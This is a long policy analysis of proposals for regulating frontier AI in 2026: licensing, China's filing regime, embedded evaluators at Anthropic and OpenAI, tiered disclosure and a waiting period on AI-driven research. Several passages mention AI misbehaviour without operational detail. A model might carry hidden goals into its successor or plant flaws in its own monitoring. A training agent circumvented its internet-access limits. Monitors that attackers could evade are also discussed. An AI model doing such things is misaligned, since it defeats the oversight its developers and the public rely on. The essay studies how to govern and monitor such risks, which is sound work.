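| Altman's testimony (2023) | The developer, above a level of capability | Before development, with power to withdraw the licence |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | The developer | Before and during operation |
| Anderljung and colleagues (2023) | Deploying a model, potentially also training one | Before release or training |
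| Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Releasing a model, but only by taking part in tests | Before release |
| Anthropic's framework (2026) | Nothing, unless the agency objects | Around or after release |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Nothing | After an incident |
| National AI Charter framework (2026) | The company and each high-risk system | Before operation and before release |

Democrats agree that AI needs rules but are divided over licensing and chartering, according to the National Law Review. They will control Congress from January.

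### China's filing system

China already has an approval regime. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most chatbots. The procedure is legally a filing, but companies normally wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China to accept it before they launch. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only at the end of August.

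China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the test in a technical document published in 2024. A company must prepare at least 2,000 questions and check the model's answers to a sample of 1,000, of which at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of harmless ones. Most of the test concerns content, including whether answers violate "core socialist values". The state can set a pass mark for this because it decides which answers are acceptable, but it would be much harder to agree on a pass mark for the chance that a model will help cause an epidemic.

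By the end of 2024 the administration had accepted 302 services. The system has not stopped new companies from entering the market, as DeepSeek and Moonshot both grew under it. It also applies to services rather than to the publication of weights, and Chinese companies have published some of the world's best open models. But companies have little protection against arbitrary decisions. In 2024 the *Financial Times* quoted an employee of one AI company who said it had failed its first review for reasons that were not very clear, and the whole process took months.

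The Chinese rules do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer can therefore use a powerful model internally without going through this process.

### What aircraft and drugs have that AI lacks

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell studied these comparisons in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. Its great advantage is that companies run experiments they would otherwise skip, because they cannot sell the product without them. But they doubt that a simple version would suit frontier AI, because the product is hard to define, many of its possible harms are deeply uncertain, and several companies may share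 responsibility for one system. Approval needs an agreed test, a stable product and a point at which authorities can intervene before any harm occurs.

AI most clearly lacks an agreed test. Drug companies compare patients who receive a medicine with patients who do not, and can discuss with the regulator in advance what result would count as success. Aircraft makers work to numerical targets. FAA guidance says that a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers check this by calculating the risk from the measured failure rates of parts and an understanding of how the parts work together, not by flying a billion hours. There is no comparable method for calculating the risk of a language model.

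Heron shows how little a successful test can prove. After the company rebuilt the filter, the evaluator failed to get past it in 3,000 attempts. By a simple statistical rule, if an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

If people with bad intentions make 100,000 attempts a year, as many as 100 could succeed. That upper limit is reliable only if they are no more skilled than the evaluator and Heron behaves the same in tests as in real use. The agency would also have to decide whether 100 successes is too many, which depends on how much each one helps someone build a weapon.

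Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more basic objection in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). They argue that the same output can be harmless or dangerous depending on who uses it and how. A request for a fraudulent email may contain nothing that distinguishes it from a request for ordinary marketing. This is a good reason not to expect a pre-release test to prevent fraud. The argument is weaker for detailed instructions on making a virus more contagious, which few people need for a legitimate purpose.

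AI products also change more often than drugs do. A pill's chemical composition stays the same, while a developer may change its model's training, filters and tools several times a year. Regulators have dealt with changing products before. Aircraft manufacturers need new approval for major modifications but not for minor ones such as replacing a seat. Anthropic similarly proposes a new system card only when a model is materially more capable than earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards. Under the framework, the developer would make the initial decision about what counts as material.

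The pace of AI development makes approval before release harder. Amodei himself complains that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe. Leading developers increase their training compute four- or fivefold each year, so by the end of even a six-month review, they would be training models with about twice as much compute.

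Regulators can intervene before an unsafe drug harms the public because companies need permission even to test it on people. An AI developer needs no such permission to test or use a model internally, although legislators could change this. Regulators have less control once a company has published a model's weights. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, regulators around the world grounded every aircraft of that type. An agency could similarly order the shutdown of a model that runs on its developer's computers, but it could not find and delete every downloaded copy of a published one.

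Of these three problems, the missing test is the hardest for legislators to solve, because they cannot create the science by passing a law. They could still require the best tests available and let the agency replace them as better ones appear. Failing those tests badly would justify blocking a model, but approval would not prove that a model is safe.

### Incumbents and open models

Critics of licensing have long argued that it protects large companies from competition. OpenAI can afford lawyers and safety staff to deal with a regulator, while a new rival may not be able to. The established companies also know more about the technology than the agency, whose officials may hope to work for them later. Political scientists call it regulatory capture when an agency serves the industry it is supposed to oversee. Many people were suspicious of Altman's request for licences in 2023 for this reason.

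Banking, the model for Jayapal's charter, gives this argument some support. More than 100 new banks opened in a typical year before the 2008 financial crisis, but very few did in the years after it, when regulation became stricter. However, Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated that at least 75% of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation, because low interest rates and weak demand made new banks unprofitable.

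The argument is much stronger against some proposals than others. A start-up that spends $200 million a year on research and earns $50 million would have no duties under Anthropic's framework, whatever it trained, but would apparently need a charter under Jayapal's before doing any business. Anthropic's exemption would not help a company that outgrows it, but by then the company would be spending at least $1 billion a year on research or earning more than $500 million from AI.

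Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible Nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023), add that licensing could make AI less safe. If a handful of approved models served the whole economy, a single flaw could affect everyone at once. They also argue that licensing would be hard to enforce as training becomes cheaper and more people become able to build the restricted models. The programmer and AI researcher Jeremy Howard argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing would leave only a few companies and governments with full access to the most powerful models, giving them far more power than everyone else. He wants governments to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development.

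The law would especially disadvantage open models, even if it never mentioned them. If Heron's developer wanted to publish the weights, anyone who downloaded the model could remove the filter, so the evaluator would have to judge Heron without it and would almost certainly object. Heron could therefore fail as a free download even if it passed as a paid service. Anthropic, which does not publish the weights of its leading models, would benefit from this difference.

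The difference is still justified for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because nobody can undo the release of its weights, but not for models without such abilities. Much therefore depends on how cautiously the agency interprets "significant risk". An American agency also cannot stop a foreign company from publishing an equivalent model. If that happens a year after the refusal, the refusal will have given people a year to prepare. Anthropic's framework includes some of the preparations, such as requiring synthetic DNA makers to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

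### Officials with the power to refuse

A government with the power to block models can also use it to punish a company it dislikes, a risk Anthropic has already faced. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June the government used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic halted access on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The episode shows that the government can already halt a model using a law that was not written for that purpose.

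A statute with narrow grounds and a quick appeal could therefore leave officials with less discretion than they have now, but only if it also bars them from stopping models by other means. Anthropic's October draft would forbid any federal agency or officer to halt a model's development, release or internal use on its own authority. The drawback is that officials would have to persuade a judge even when they had only minutes to act. The June framework suggested a better compromise for emergencies, in which the agency could act at once but its order would expire unless a court confirmed it.

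Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use a law like the AI Kill Switch Act quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also warned of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the official standard and stop competing to exceed it. But customers cannot easily see how safe a frontier model is, so companies already have limited reason to compete on safety. Airlines and aircraft makers have achieved very low accident rates under common minimum standards.

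### Models that never reach the gate

A rule that applies only at release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents. Mandatory testing could increase the risk of such attacks if more organisations have to run dangerous experiments. Evaluators need secure facilities before the law requires them to look for dangerous abilities. Jayapal's isolated government laboratories are one solution, though someone would still have to check that the isolation worked.

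The company's researchers used Heron from January to June, while the agency and the courts were deciding whether customers could have it. If Heron helped them build a better successor, the ban delayed the company's sales but not its research. Anthropic's framework partly addresses this by requiring the six-monthly risk reports to include substantially riskier internal models and by giving evaluators access to the company's most capable models. But a company could still train a model and use it for months between two reports.

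Legislators could require approval earlier, before a company uses a new model internally in risky ways, such as giving it access to the code that trains other models. Medical regulators do something similar when they approve a small trial before a larger one. The company would start with a few supervised users in a closed environment and would need permission to expand from there. This would cover much of the internal use that approval before release misses, but it would also involve officials in everyday research decisions. Amodei's later proposal to slow development, published in September, addresses internal work more directly.

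### Regulatory markets

All of these proposals need more skilled testers than governments have. The EU's AI Office had 36 people evaluating the most advanced models when it gained its powers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested a way around this shortage in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the required result, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private organisations to achieve it. Each developer would have to hire one and follow its rules. The organisations would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that performed badly.

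For Heron, the government might set a limit on how often a skilled attacker could get past the filter. One private regulator might test this with human experts, and another with AI agents making millions of attempts. If the AI agents found more weaknesses at a lower cost, other regulators could copy the method without waiting for a change in the law. Private firms could also pay salaries closer to those at AI companies. And since the agency would not examine each model itself, its officials would have fewer opportunities to favour one developer over another.

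Amodei mentions that either regulatory markets or a government agency could carry out his plan. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verification organisations are a partial version of regulatory markets, but they could not stop a release themselves.

The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. In its June framework, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, and that the industry pay them through a common fund. The October draft would let companies pay their evaluators directly as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator could still expect to lose a client after a harsh report.

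Regulatory markets do not supply the missing test either. The government would still have to set an acceptable level of risk and have a way to tell whether a private regulator had achieved it. It could compare regulators' results within months for common problems, such as filters that fail once in 50 attempts, but a regulator that was poor at preventing a catastrophe that might happen once in a century could keep its licence for decades before anyone found out.

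## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In the Heron example, the company's researchers could keep using the model while a court kept it off the market. In October 2026, Anthropic began testing a way for outsiders to see such internal use by letting a small team of evaluators work inside the company with almost the same access as its own staff.

### The case against secret development

Stix and colleagues wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors* for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. One of their main worries was that a model doing AI research might have picked up a goal its developers did not intend. It could then train its successor to share that goal, or leave a flaw in the software that monitors it. As models take over more of the work, fewer people would read the code where the flaw might show up. The paper recommends that companies set rules for what each internal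 model may do, create a body to oversee internal use, and share the most important facts with selected outsiders, including governments.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a broader argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If a company built it and told almost nobody, a few employees would decide whether it was safe. They would be busy, share many assumptions and have a stake in the answer. Most of the world's safety researchers would not know the system existed, so they could not correct the employees' mistakes. The same employees would also hold a great deal of power that no court or legislature knew about.

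The one safety benefit of secrecy is that rivals may slow down if they don't know how far ahead the leader is. But secrecy is most effective at keeping information from voters and independent scientists, and a foreign intelligence service may well obtain it anyway.

Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who disagree about much of AI policy, proposed four transparency measures in *Time* magazine in 2024. Companies would tell the public when they first saw a major new capability in a model, even an unreleased one. They would publish the goals and rules they train their models to follow, and also their safety cases (structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable). The law would protect employees who report dangers. SB 53 has since protected some of those employees and required summaries of risk assessments, but it does not make companies announce new internal capabilities or publish their models'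 goals.

To judge the risk of internal deployment, an outsider would need to know at least four things:

- What the best internal model can do. Test results for the best model on sale may be months behind.
- What the company uses it for. A model that can change the code of its own monitoring system is riskier than the same model summarising meetings.
- Who has access, including whether anyone can use a version that never refuses a request.
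- What goals the developer has written for it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish such documents for their main products, but a specialised internal model may follow different instructions.

The first three can change within weeks, whereas companies normally send California their summaries of internal risk only every three months.

### Two promises in September

Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in his essay on pacing on 12 September 2026. The evaluators are to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. On the same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

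METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already reviewed Anthropic's work from outside in 2025, using internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A reviewer working this way has to know what to ask for. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to staff. They may therefore notice a problem that nobody thought to mention.

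The companies were less open in private at first. As late as 5 October, both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. They feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

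### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees can talk to them much as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

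The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' internal design. Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work with other companies, though it says it will generally try to share details when a risk assessment really needs them (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). The six also work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what they see.

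METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's permission. Anthropic can insist on redactions only in narrow categories it defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Newer evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

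METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. It relies mostly on philanthropy, has a small contract with the EU's AI Office, and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. It does make considerable free use of the companies' models, which is worth real money, although it could hardly evaluate the models without using them.

No law requires Anthropic to keep METR as an evaluator, so the company can end the arrangement. For now, METR's main protection is that ending it would embarrass Anthropic, especially after Amodei publicly called on his competitors to accept evaluators.

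### The first report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR then listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

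The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on a question where competent people could disagree.

Ajeya Cotra had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026). She wrote in a personal capacity, though she worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. She argues that it is too early to speak of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are vague and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She wants evaluators to behave like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can. She argues that this would let other companies copy safety methods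 that work, and let researchers who do not profit from AI join the debate. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, which they cannot do from a verdict alone.

Research acceleration was a hard subject for a first report because a detailed account of how AI speeds up Anthropic's work would show competitors much of how to do the same. A report on whether the company follows its own safety policy would contain fewer trade secrets, so heavy redactions in it would be harder to defend.

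### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run in the first phase |
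| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are good and their tasks useful, but that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors do not have access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and can talk to only some employees. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first task on Amodei's list. Goodfire's independence is also open to question, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, although Goodfire turned the offer down.

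An unusual restriction bars Apollo from publishing anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety test. Apollo can look for records that prove it. If it finds none and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

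Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise. They have a grievance, but they worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and know how the company deals with outsiders. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. It plans to give Transluce broader access for a second assessment in early 2027, and has provisionally agreed to a second assessment with METR.

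### Bank examiners and Enron's auditors

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it says the parallel is imperfect. In the United States, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, but it pays for them through compulsory fees that fund the regulator.

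Arthur Andersen's position at Enron was very different. Andersen audited the energy company until Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding much of its debt. The auditors had offices in Enron's building and extensive access to its accounts. But Enron had hired them, and in 2000 it paid them $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. When Carl Bass, an Andersen partner, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from its Enron work.

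| | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Can the company end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners at a national bank | The government | Banks, through compulsory fees | No |
| Arthur Andersen at Enron | Enron | Enron | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Mostly METR's donors | Yes |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes |

METR is more independent than Andersen was, because it earns no fees that Anthropic could take away. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is closer to Enron's with Andersen. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly to test its models and safeguards, and that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better but does not exist yet.

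Legal power does not guarantee good supervision either. The *New York Times* reported that about 110 federal examiners were working inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in its London office ran up losses that eventually reached $6.2 billion. A Senate investigation later found that the bank had omitted data about the trades from its regular reports to the regulator. The examiners had the right to see the data but did not notice in time that it was missing.

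METR has six people at Anthropic. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team of this size would spend most of its time keeping up with the documents, and that whatever it never reached would not appear in any press release. He would still rather have the six people there than have no one. A small team can do useful work if it picks one question and says what it left out, but its silence on other subjects is not evidence that they are free of problems.

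### Pay, revolving doors and authority

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, made the fullest case against Anthropic's plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but argues that AI companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves, and that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic.

Karpf begins with pay, saying that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that for similar work alongside its staff, he argues, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from people with a large stake in the company.

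The industry could easily afford to pay evaluators well. Six evaluators earning $400,000 each would cost $2.4 million a year. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and $200 million a year from one of them could pay 500 such salaries. The common fund that Anthropic suggested in June could pay competitive salaries without letting any company cut off an evaluator it disliked.

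Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but someone who owns no shares may still hope for a job there, and that conflict of interest is harder to prevent. Congress faced this problem after Enron. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 bars an accounting firm from auditing a company for a year if a member of the firm's audit team has just become one of the company's top financial officers. It also stops auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it created a board to inspect auditors. Legislators could write similar rules for AI, but strict ones would shrink the pool of experts, and Karpf himself notes that AI safety is a very small world.

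His most serious objection is that outside evaluators lack authority. He argues that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose large fines, and that without such powers the industry captures its monitors. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". This is correct as a matter of law, even though METR has a right to publish.

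Amodei now largely agrees that the arrangement needs a legal basis, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for federal legislation. A statute could specify who appoints the evaluators, protect them from dismissal and punish a company that hid evidence. Karpf would not be satisfied with a statute written by the companies, and would rather see the Federal Trade Commission enforce existing law more aggressively. The two approaches are compatible, because a regulator needs inside evidence to prove that a company misled the public, and permanent evaluators could supply some of it.

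### The White House Accord and two California bills

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing to a common American rule. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed it on 29 September. The companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. They also agreed to internal controls and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

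The accord also gives no clear instructions on how to conduct the reviews, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of a Reuters report. OpenAI could therefore claim that its four limited agreements fulfil its promise, and it may be right. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent evaluations, broad access to models and protection for evaluators from retaliation by the companies. METR reported in November 2025 that its staff had contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, but no law requires companies to follow it.

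Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models, a form of the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark proposed. Each organisation applying would have had to submit a plan explaining how it would audit developers, what risks it would test for and how it would stay independent of the industry. The Attorney General could have withdrawn the designation if the organisation lost its independence or failed to follow its plan.

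Certification under that version of SB 813 was voluntary, but a developer with a certified model could use the certificate as a defence if sued over an injury or property damage. This would give companies a reason to invite auditors in, but also to prefer lenient ones, because an undeserved certificate would give the same protection. The scheme would depend on the Attorney General noticing which auditors were too lenient.

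AB 1405, a more modest bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require people who carry out AI audits under state law to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and accept complaints of misconduct. A register does not require any company to have an audit. It would be most useful alongside a law that does, such as Illinois's SB 315, because it would help companies and officials avoid auditors with a bad record.

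### Openness and security

Some of what an evaluator sees should stay secret. Thieves could use information about where a company stores its model weights and who can copy them. Attackers could use the exact wording that gets past a safety filter, or a list of actions that a monitoring system misses. Competitors would learn most from training methods and model designs. But a company can usually publish how many incidents it has had, how much of its research AI does and what goals it gives its models without helping attackers. Capabilities are harder to classify, because announcing that an unreleased model is very good at hacking warns the public but also alerts thieves that the model is worth stealing.

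Evaluators can become targets. In March 2026 attackers stole METR's key for accessing public models and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data (METR's *Update on Security at METR* (2026)). METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. If a dozen evaluators each had deep access to every frontier company, a spy could target the evaluator with the weakest defences.

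METR reduces this risk by limiting what its own people know. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see what the model writes. METR also warns staff against confirming that they lack access to something, because a rival could then work out by elimination what they do have access to.

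Tiered disclosure applies the same idea to everyone outside the company, giving each audience only the detail it needs. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitoring system catches 95 of those and misses five, or about 1,800 a year. The company could tell the public the 95% figure and the number of serious incidents without revealing how to evade the monitoring.

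| Audience | What it would receive about the monitoring system |
|---|---|
| Public | The share of harmful actions it catches, the number of serious incidents and how the company tested it |
| Regulator | A description of each serious incident, the kinds of action it misses and the plan to fix them |
| Embedded evaluator | Full records of the agents' actions, the monitor's settings and the chance to run new tests |

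The United States lacks most of the middle tier. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers to tell the federal government about their plans to train the largest models, their test results and their security measures. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) supported the idea, but the rule never took effect. So when METR and Anthropic disagree about a redaction, METR can complain in public, but no official can read the hidden passage and overrule the company. A regulator with the full report could decide such disputes, much as a judge can read a confidential document in private before deciding whether to release it.

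Disclosure can also discourage companies from looking for problems they would then have to report. METR made this point in an earlier note on what companies should share about risks, according to a summary by PulseAugur. An embedded evaluator partly addresses this problem because it can run a test that the company would rather not run. In the example, it could plant 1,000 harmful actions among the agents' ordinary work and count how many the monitor caught, if the company had agreed to give it that much access.

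## A waiting period before AI helps build the next AI

A law that Dario Amodei proposed on 30 November 2026 would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new and significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend that period substantially. Embedded evaluators can observe a company using a model this way, but they have no power to delay it.

The proposal targets recursive self-improvement, which Amodei describes as a spectrum in a passage quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). At one end, companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data. At the other end is "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks that AI can't do this yet but may be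 able to soon, and that no company should let it.

The wait would give people time to find hidden flaws in a new model before it could pass them on to the next one. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running out of control.

### Waiting periods and safety thresholds

The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei wants in a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises the others. Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators and assess risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use. The government or licensed third parties would test the models and could block internal training as well as releases. The law would also set capability thresholds. If a model crossed one without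 matching gains in safety and security, the company could not continue to train or deploy it.

A waiting period ends on a fixed date, even if nobody has learned anything about the model, whereas a threshold holds until the company produces evidence. Amodei suggested a system of checkpoints similar to thresholds in September, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* Thresholds would address the danger more directly, but they need an agreed test of whether a model is safe enough, which approval regimes also lack. Officials could enforce a wait without such a test, as long as they could tell which models it covered and what the company was doing with them.

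Amodei also wants the federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and says that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points. By contrast, Anthropic's October draft bill would have overridden some state rules.

### What Anthropic has done itself

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. It will not use a model that advances the frontier for research meant to make future models more capable until 14 days after it finishes training that model. Safety and security work is exempt. The company may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. However, Amodei calls all of Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

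The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Amodei says no incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if the company isn't satisfied by January. Dozens of technical staff have moved from capability teams to safety and security, and Parekh reports that more than 100 others are following. They have found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's systems, using the company's own models for much of the searching. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

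The six-week delay probably hinders Anthropic more than the 14-day wait, because it holds up a training run, while the wait only changes which model the researchers may use in the meantime.

### From the 2023 pause letter to a speed limit

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei declined to sign, according to Banyan Hill's *This AI Insider Is Sounding the Alarm*, and no leading company paused.

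In his September 2026 essay, Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because companies would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could learn little about those dangers from studying them. Today's models do both. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would spend the time on better monitoring and containment, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and testing.

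He gives two reasons for slowing down now. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He fears that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody has tested this personal worry.

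Researchers had discussed the first danger for years. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that many developers' own safety policies already covered the risks of AI doing AI research autonomously. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* says that the need for more compute has slowed the race between companies, partly because they sometimes have to wait for new hardware. If AI finds improvements that need no new hardware, that delay matters less, and a legal waiting period would partly replace it.

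In July 2026, AI company employees signed a letter seeking government support for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The 2023 letter had instead asked companies to stop for six months. The AI Futures Project suggests that domestic regulation might be a good place to start.

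OpenAI paused some of its work after the Hugging Face attack. In August it said it had halted for two weeks the reinforcement learning intended for deployment of its latest models, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It paused again in late September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, and shelved a model planned for October. These pauses followed specific failures, and OpenAI alone decided when to end them. Under Amodei's proposal, a company would have to wait after every major advance, even if nothing had gone wrong.

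Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic days before Amodei's September essay, said companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). In that essay, Amodei mentioned a speed limit on recursive self-improvement only as a subject for global talks, but by November he wanted Congress to impose one on American companies.

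### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's automation index, published in September, estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate. The index measures who does the work, not how fast the company advances. If Claude does a quarter of the tasks but everyone still spends most of the month waiting for a training run to finish, the next model will arrive only slightly sooner.

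The company had not reported a sustained doubling of speed in its published estimates. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the safety document for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A later document for the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of about 1.7.

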